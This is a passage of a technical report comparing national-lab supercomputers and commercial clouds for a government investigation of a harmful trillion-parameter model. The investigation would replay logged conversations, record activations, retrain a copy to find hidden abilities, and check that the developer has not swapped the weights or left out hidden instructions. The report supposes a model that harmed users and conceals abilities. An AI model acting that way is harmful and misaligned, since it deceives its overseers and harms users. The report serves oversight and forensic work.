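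NVIDIA's library addresses this problem by measuring how widely the numbers vary before each multiplication. It adds slices where necessary and returns to the FP64 circuits when emulation would take too long. This protects accuracy but reduces speed. Restoring the small entry in the example takes six more slices, which raises the number of multiplications from 36 to 105. Returning to the FP64 circuits is a reasonable last resort on Rubin but is very slow on Blackwell Ultra.

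A more basic objection is that many simulations spend little time multiplying dense matrices. A weather model mostly updates each point on a grid from its neighbours, and emulation does not speed that up. NVIDIA replies that memory bandwidth limits most of this work, so more FP64 circuits would not help either. The numbers support NVIDIA for the simplest operations. Multiplying one long list of numbers by a constant and adding it to another takes two operations for every 24 bytes moved to or from memory. At Rubin's bandwidth of about 21 TB/s, the GPU can do 1.7 trillion such operations a second, a twentieth of what its FP64 circuits allow.

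The disagreement is over programs between these extremes. Rubin's FP64 circuits limit a program's speed once it performs more than about 1.7 operations for every byte it moves. Programs that do so without using large dense matrices, such as some that calculate chemical reactions point by point, would run faster with more FP64 hardware, and emulation can't replace that hardware. How much of the laboratories' work falls into this group has to be measured, and tests by AMD and NVIDIA won't convince everyone because both companies are selling chips.

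The weapons laboratories have also spent decades comparing experiments with the results of codes run in ordinary FP64 arithmetic. They would want to repeat many of those comparisons before trusting emulated results, even if the errors were tiny.

### What the choice means for a shared machine

Language models don't need FP64, so the choice affects an investigator only by influencing what the laboratories buy and which software their machines can run.

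If emulation proves good enough, the laboratories can run their simulations on the same chips that AI developers use. The next machine they buy for physics would then come with large memory, current number formats and tuned inference software at no extra cost. Los Alamos seems to be taking this path while keeping a fallback. Mission will include 2,300 Vera processors without GPUs, which can run codes in ordinary FP64. NVIDIA reports that one of these processors ran a heat-transfer simulation over three times as fast as a processor in Crossroads.

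If emulation disappoints, simulation users will want chips like the MI430X. These have 432 GB of memory, so they should still handle large models well. But they may sell in small numbers, as Aurora's Max 1550 did, and AMD's engineers may tune new routines for the MI455X first. The two AMD chips are related, so the MI430X could probably use many of the same routines, just as El Capitan's MI300A benefits from work on the MI300X. If Lux is still in service in 2028, Oak Ridge could also use it for models that run badly on Discovery.

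## The machines compared on one investigation

Suppose a government receives the weights of a mixture-of-experts model that has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The model has caused harm through a public service, and investigators have 100,000 recorded conversations in which it may have behaved the same way. They want to replay all the conversations, record activations on some, and retrain a copy of the model to look for hidden abilities.

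This comparison uses a hypothetical model with the dimensions of Kimi-K2.5. It arrives in BF16, so its weights take up 2 TB. Each conversation is 10,000 tokens long, and the investigators have the model write 1,000 new tokens at the end of each one. During the replay, the model reads a billion tokens and writes 100 million. Recording one vector per layer for 1,000 of the conversations produces 8.7 TB of data, and the retraining uses another billion tokens. The results below are estimates because nobody appears to have published a test of such a model on any of the five machines.

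### Where the model fits

| Machine | HBM per node | Usable formats | Nodes for weights and working room | Share of machine | Network per node |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 512 GB | BF16, FP16, INT8 | 5 | 0.05% | Slingshot, 100 GB/s |
| Aurora | 768 GB | BF16, FP16, INT8, INT4 | 5 | 0.05% | Slingshot, 200 GB/s |
| El Capitan | 512 GB (480 usable) | BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8 | 5 | 0.04% | Slingshot, 100 GB/s |
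| Venado | 384 GB | BF16, FP16, FP8, INT8 | 6 | 0.9% | Slingshot, 100 GB/s |
| Lux | 2,304 GB | BF16, FP16, FP8, FP4 | 1 | 0.2% | Ethernet, 400 GB/s |

Aurora's figure assumes that vLLM uses eight of the twelve tiles in each node, as Argonne recommends. If it used all twelve, three nodes would be enough. Venado's figure assumes four superchips per node. If the developer had served the model in FP8, the model would need three nodes on El Capitan or Venado and half a node on Lux. Frontier and Aurora would save the same space only if someone wrote routines to unpack FP8 during the computation.

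A closed model could be much larger. If it had five trillion parameters, its weights would take 10 TB of memory in BF16, and full retraining would take 80 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. Allowing another 50% for activations brings the total to 120 TB.

| Five trillion parameters | Nodes to run it | Share | Nodes to retrain it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 25 | 0.3% | 235 | 2.4% |
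| Aurora | 25 | 0.2% | 157 | 1.5% |
| El Capitan | 25 | 0.2% | 250 | 2.2% |
| Venado | 30 | 5% | 313 | 49% |
| Lux | 5 | 1% | 53 | about 10% |

Even this model would be a small job for the three largest machines. Retraining it on Venado would take half the machine, unless the team moved some of the data to the processors' memory.

### How fast the model could write

To write one token, the GPUs have to fetch all the weights that the token uses. On Frontier this gives:

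32 billion weights × 2 bytes = 64 GB per token

8 half-GPUs × 1.6 TB/s = 12.8 TB/s per node

64 GB ÷ 12.8 TB/s = 5 milliseconds per token

A single conversation can therefore get at most 200 tokens a second. Having five nodes doesn't raise this limit, because the nodes in a pipeline work one after another.

The same calculation gives 130 tokens a second on Aurora (with eight tiles per node) and 220 on El Capitan, both from measured bandwidth. Using peak bandwidth, it gives 250 on Venado and 1,000 on Lux.

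Real speeds will be far lower. Memory doesn't reach its peak bandwidth, the GPUs wait for one another twice in every layer, and each layer starts many small routines whose overhead the calculation doesn't include. With a single user, the MI250 server running DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Sandia's MI300A node both reached about a tenth or less of the speed their memory allowed. A tenth of the limit is a reasonable figure for planning, or about 20 tokens a second per conversation on Frontier.

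Running many conversations at once raises the total, but free memory limits how many fit. Each Frontier half-GPU has 14 GB left once the weights are loaded. The key-value cache for an 11,000-token conversation takes about 0.77 GB. Each node stores only the fifth of the cache that belongs to its layers, but each of its eight half-GPUs keeps a copy of that fifth. Fifty conversations therefore take 7.7 GB on each half-GPU, which leaves the rest of the 14 GB as working space.

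With fifty conversations and five nodes, each node handles ten tokens at a time. Every token goes to 8 of the 384 experts in a layer, and some tokens share experts, so the ten tokens together use about 19% of them. Each node must read about 80 GB to process the ten tokens, which takes 6.3 milliseconds. The five nodes could write at most 1,600 tokens a second, or about 160 at the planning rate. At the planning rate, twenty copies would write all 100 million tokens in about nine hours.

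### The whole job

The next table extends these estimates to the other machines. It assumes that each machine runs 20 copies of the model for the replay. For reading and retraining, it assumes a fifth of peak BF16 speed, which is close to the 18% or so that the MI250 server reached when reading long prompts. For Aurora, it uses a fifth of the measured speed instead. It allows 24 TB of memory for retraining, including 8 TB for activations.

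| Machine | Nodes for 20 copies | Reading | Writing | Nodes for retraining | Retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | 100 (1%) | 35 minutes | 9 hours | 47 | 3.7 hours |
| Aurora | 100 (0.9%) | 32 minutes | 13 hours | 32 | 3.3 hours |
| El Capitan | 100 (0.9%) | 14 minutes | 8 hours | 50 | 1.4 hours |
| Venado | 120 (19%) | 11 minutes | 6 hours | 63 | 1.1 hours |
| Lux | 20 (4%) | 13 minutes | 7 hours | 11 | 1.2 hours |

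Any of these times could be wrong by a factor of three. Even so, each machine could do all the computing in a few days at most, and the replay would displace much other work only on Venado.

The number format could matter more than the choice of machine. In BF16, the weights fill most of a Lux node and leave room for only about 27 conversations. If the developer had served the model in FP8 or INT4, the node could handle hundreds. At the 4,400 tokens a second estimated earlier for DeepSeek V3.2 on Georgiou's server, twenty such servers would generate the 100 million tokens in about 20 minutes. Georgiou's prompts were only 500 tokens long, though, and longer conversations would slow the servers down.

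Only some of the conversations are recorded because storage is limited. OLCF lists a project quota of 50 TB for shared space on Frontier's file system and 200 TB in the archive. Recording 1,000 conversations produces 8.7 TB, which fits in either, but recording all 100,000 would produce 870 TB. On Aurora, the processors' memory could hold the recordings before they are written to disk. According to ALCF's *Aurora System Updates* (2025), users can have about 960 GB per node, enough for about a hundred conversations.

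All five machines have ample capacity for the job, but on each a team would have to prove that the model runs correctly before trusting its behaviour. The machines differ in how hard that check would be and who could do it. Venado is the closest match to most developers' software but, like El Capitan, it is on a classified network. Lux is open to more experts and can hold the whole model in one node. Frontier and Aurora are open to those experts too, but a new model is more likely to need custom routines there.

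### A benchmark for low precision

FP64 speed is a poor measure of a machine's performance on language models, so a government might look for a ranking that uses smaller number formats. HPL-MxP, formerly called HPL-AI, seems to offer one. It is a variant of HPL, the test used for the TOP500 list.

Both tests solve a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a matrix with n rows and columns. HPL works in FP64 throughout. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, explain that the newer test first factorizes A into two triangular matrices at lower precision, which gives an approximate answer quickly. It then corrects this answer in FP64 with an iterative method called GMRES, until the error passes the same check as in HPL. The score is

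(⅔n³ + ³⁄₂n²) ÷ t,

where t is the total time. The numerator is the number of operations that HPL would need, so the score measures how fast an FP64 machine would have to be to finish in the same time.

In November 2026, El Capitan scored 16.7 exaflops, Aurora 11.6 and Frontier 11.4, according to *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026) from the Russian publisher Открытые системы. These scores are about 9, 11 and 8 times the machines' FP64 results in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026).

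The number of operations grows with n³ for the factorization but only with n² for the corrections. Lockwood points out in *HPL-MxP* that at large sizes nearly all the time goes to the factorization, so the test mostly measures how fast the chips multiply matrices at low precision. Switching from FP16 to FP8 roughly doubled the score, though the problem being solved was no harder. After entrants began submitting FP8 results around November 2025, the organisers required at least 16 bits.

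This is a poor guide to how fast a model can write text. During the factorization, a GPU can use each number it fetches hundreds of times. When a model writes text for one user, the GPU performs two operations with each two-byte weight, or one operation per byte. Half of a Frontier accelerator can perform about 120 BF16 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

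HPL-MxP scores also rise with the size of the machine. Lux's total BF16 peak is only about 10 exaflops, so it could not match any of the three scores. Yet one Lux node could in principle generate text for a single conversation five times as fast as five Frontier nodes. The score is somewhat more relevant to reading long logs, which uses large matrix multiplications, but it does not test how tokens are routed to experts or how good the inference software is.

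A related benchmark, HPG-MxP, uses sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025) explains that this benchmark is useful because most scientific simulations are limited by memory bandwidth, so fast low-precision arithmetic helps them less than HPL-MxP scores would lead one to expect. Memory bandwidth also limits language models when they generate text, but timing an actual model would be more informative than either benchmark.

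### Getting nodes at short notice

Aurora's ordinary queues fit this investigation badly. ALCF's *Running Jobs on Aurora* lists a "capacity" queue for jobs of 1 to 16 nodes, which can run for seven days, and a production queue for jobs of at least 256 nodes. Between those sizes, it lists only a debugging queue with a one-hour limit and a visualization queue, available by request, for up to 32 nodes and eight hours. A capacity job could hold three copies of the model, and each user can run two such jobs. But the 100-node replay and the 32-node retraining run are both too large for the capacity queue and too small for the production queue. The team could instead request 256 nodes, 2.4% of the machine, and run 51 copies for up to 12 hours, which would be enough for the whole replay by the estimates above.

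Asking for more nodes would also help the job start sooner. Under ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy*, larger jobs get higher priority, and most weeks the very largest get an extra boost. A project that needs different treatment must request a reservation at least five business days in advance.

Argonne already allows preemption, in which an urgent job stops others and takes their nodes, on two smaller machines. ALCF's *Running Jobs on Polaris* describes a "demand" queue, open only by request, whose jobs can kill those in a "preemptable" queue. A demand job can use up to 56 nodes for one hour. Polaris has NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and 56 nodes have about 9 TB of HBM, enough for three copies of the model, but loading the weights would take part of the hour. ALCF's *Running Jobs on Crux* describes a similar arrangement with up to 64 nodes, but Crux has no GPUs. Aurora's list of queues includes no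 demand queue. Adding one would require a policy change and users willing to run jobs that might be killed, but no new hardware.

El Capitan's limits are more convenient. *El Capitan*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), lists a debugging queue in which a job can use 32 nodes for two hours. Those nodes can hold six copies of the model while a team gets the software working. The full replay would fit within the 24-hour limit for ordinary jobs. However, the queues for ordinary and very large jobs are never active at the same time, so the team might have to wait for a very large job to finish. Users also need a "bank", an account that LLNL charges for their computing time, and must fill in a form to request dedicated time beyond the normal limits.

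A laboratory's management can set such rules aside. On 24 October 2025, ALCF reserved 8,200 of Aurora's nodes from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. for debugging and large runs (*Recurring 8200 Node Reservation on Aurora Ends Today*, 2025). An investigation would need about a hundred nodes. If the Energy Department treated the investigation as an emergency, the team could probably get them within a day. Otherwise, it might wait a week or more.

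### From receiving the weights to a first result

The computing takes hours, but preparing for it could take weeks. The following estimates compare a familiar design from a helpful developer with a new design from a developer that provides only the weights.

| Step | Familiar design, with help | New design, without help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts and security terms | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
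| Getting nodes | 1 to 7 days | 1 to 7 days |
| Copying and loading the weights | Under a day | Under a day |
| Porting to Venado or Lux | 1 to 5 days | Weeks to months |
| Porting to Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan | 1 to 3 weeks | Months |
| Checking the replay | 1 to 3 days | 1 to 3 weeks |

Some of these steps can overlap. Under good conditions, a team with accounts and terms already in place could have a first reliable result on Lux or Venado about a week after receiving the weights, and on the other machines in two to four weeks. The porting estimates are the least certain, because they depend on how many of the model's components already work on the chip.

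Copying the weights is easy by comparison, since a connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 2 TB in 27 minutes. OLCF limits Globus, its transfer service, to three active transfers per user and eight across all users, so a team should send the weights as a few large files. OLCF also forbids sensitive information in the names of files and jobs, so those names should not identify the developer or the incident. For a classified machine, someone would probably carry the weights to the laboratory on drives, as OpenAI did for Venado.

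Porting means getting the developer's code, or a replacement for it, to run on the laboratory's chips. AI coding agents could shorten this step considerably, since much of the work is translating routines and fixing errors. Lockwood reported in *SC'26 recap* (2026) that scientists already run such agents on supercomputers, often before the operators are ready for them. In one study Lockwood describes, agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did, which can slow shared file systems. If the port is done on a classified network, the team would need an agent that runs inside that network. The team should also avoid using the developer's own model to port the one under investigation.

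Checking the replay takes very little computing. One copy of the model running on Frontier could score a hundred conversations, a million tokens in all, in under a minute. But if the token probabilities don't match the developer's logs, finding the fault could take days.

A laboratory could do much of this work before any incident. It could keep an open-weight model of similar size and the recording tools working on each machine, and test both after every software update. If a developer shared only its model's architecture in advance, engineers could fill the model with random weights, test whether it loads, and measure how much memory it needs and how fast it runs. They could also compare its output with the developer's if both used the same random weights.

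### Renting a commercial cluster

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Открытые системы. Even their older machines are very large. Microsoft's Eagle, which uses NVIDIA H100s, is seventh on the TOP500 list, with about two-fifths of Frontier's FP64 speed.

An investigation would need only a small part of such a cluster. Four servers with eight H100s each could hold the model in BF16, as could one server with the same chips as Lux. There is also better evidence for the speed of a commercial server. Goodfire recorded activations at 14,000 tokens a second per server, and at that speed ten servers would process all 100,000 conversations in about two hours. At an assumed price of $5 per GPU per hour, the ten servers would cost $288,000 for 30 days.

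The software is also more likely to work from the start, because developers test their models on the same kinds of servers. Lockwood, who works for the data-storage company VAST Data, found in November 2026 that agents were forcing supercomputing centres to adopt practices that cloud and AI companies had settled on years earlier. But many centres had also started offering AI models to users sooner than expected, so the gap may be closing. Lockwood saw only part of the conference, and VAST Data sells to the AI industry.

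For an open-weight model, renting cloud servers would probably give the fastest independent result, if enough were available. Finding somewhere to run a closed model is harder, because its developer would object to putting the weights in a competitor's data centre, and the government might object to using a company that has invested in the developer. Some cloud companies run separate facilities for classified government work, which would reduce the risk of theft but wouldn't remove these conflicts of interest. In an emergency, the government would also have more control over who uses its own machines.

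### Working on the developer's machines

The developer already has the right chips, a working copy of the model and the exact software from the incident. Investigators could start there within hours of reaching an agreement, without copying or porting anything. A replay there would also match the original more closely than a replay on any other machine, although differences in batching could still change individual replies.

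The obvious weakness is a lack of independence. The developer could see which experiments the investigators ran, and its engineers would control the software that produced the results. They could provide a different version of the model or leave out a filter or hidden instruction without the investigators noticing. Investigators could calculate a cryptographic hash of the weight files, a short code that changes if any bit changes, to check that nobody altered the files later. But a hash can't show that the public service used these weights at the time. For that, the team would need trustworthy deployment records or a close match with logged token probabilities.

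Using both places would avoid much of this trouble. On the developer's machines, investigators could run a few thousand ordinary prompts and some of the harmful conversations, saving the exact tokens, the probabilities and a sample of activations. They would then take the weights and these recordings to a government machine, and use the recordings to check the port. Once the results matched to within normal rounding, the team could run the remaining experiments without the developer watching. Either side could also challenge the other's findings by repeating the same prompts.
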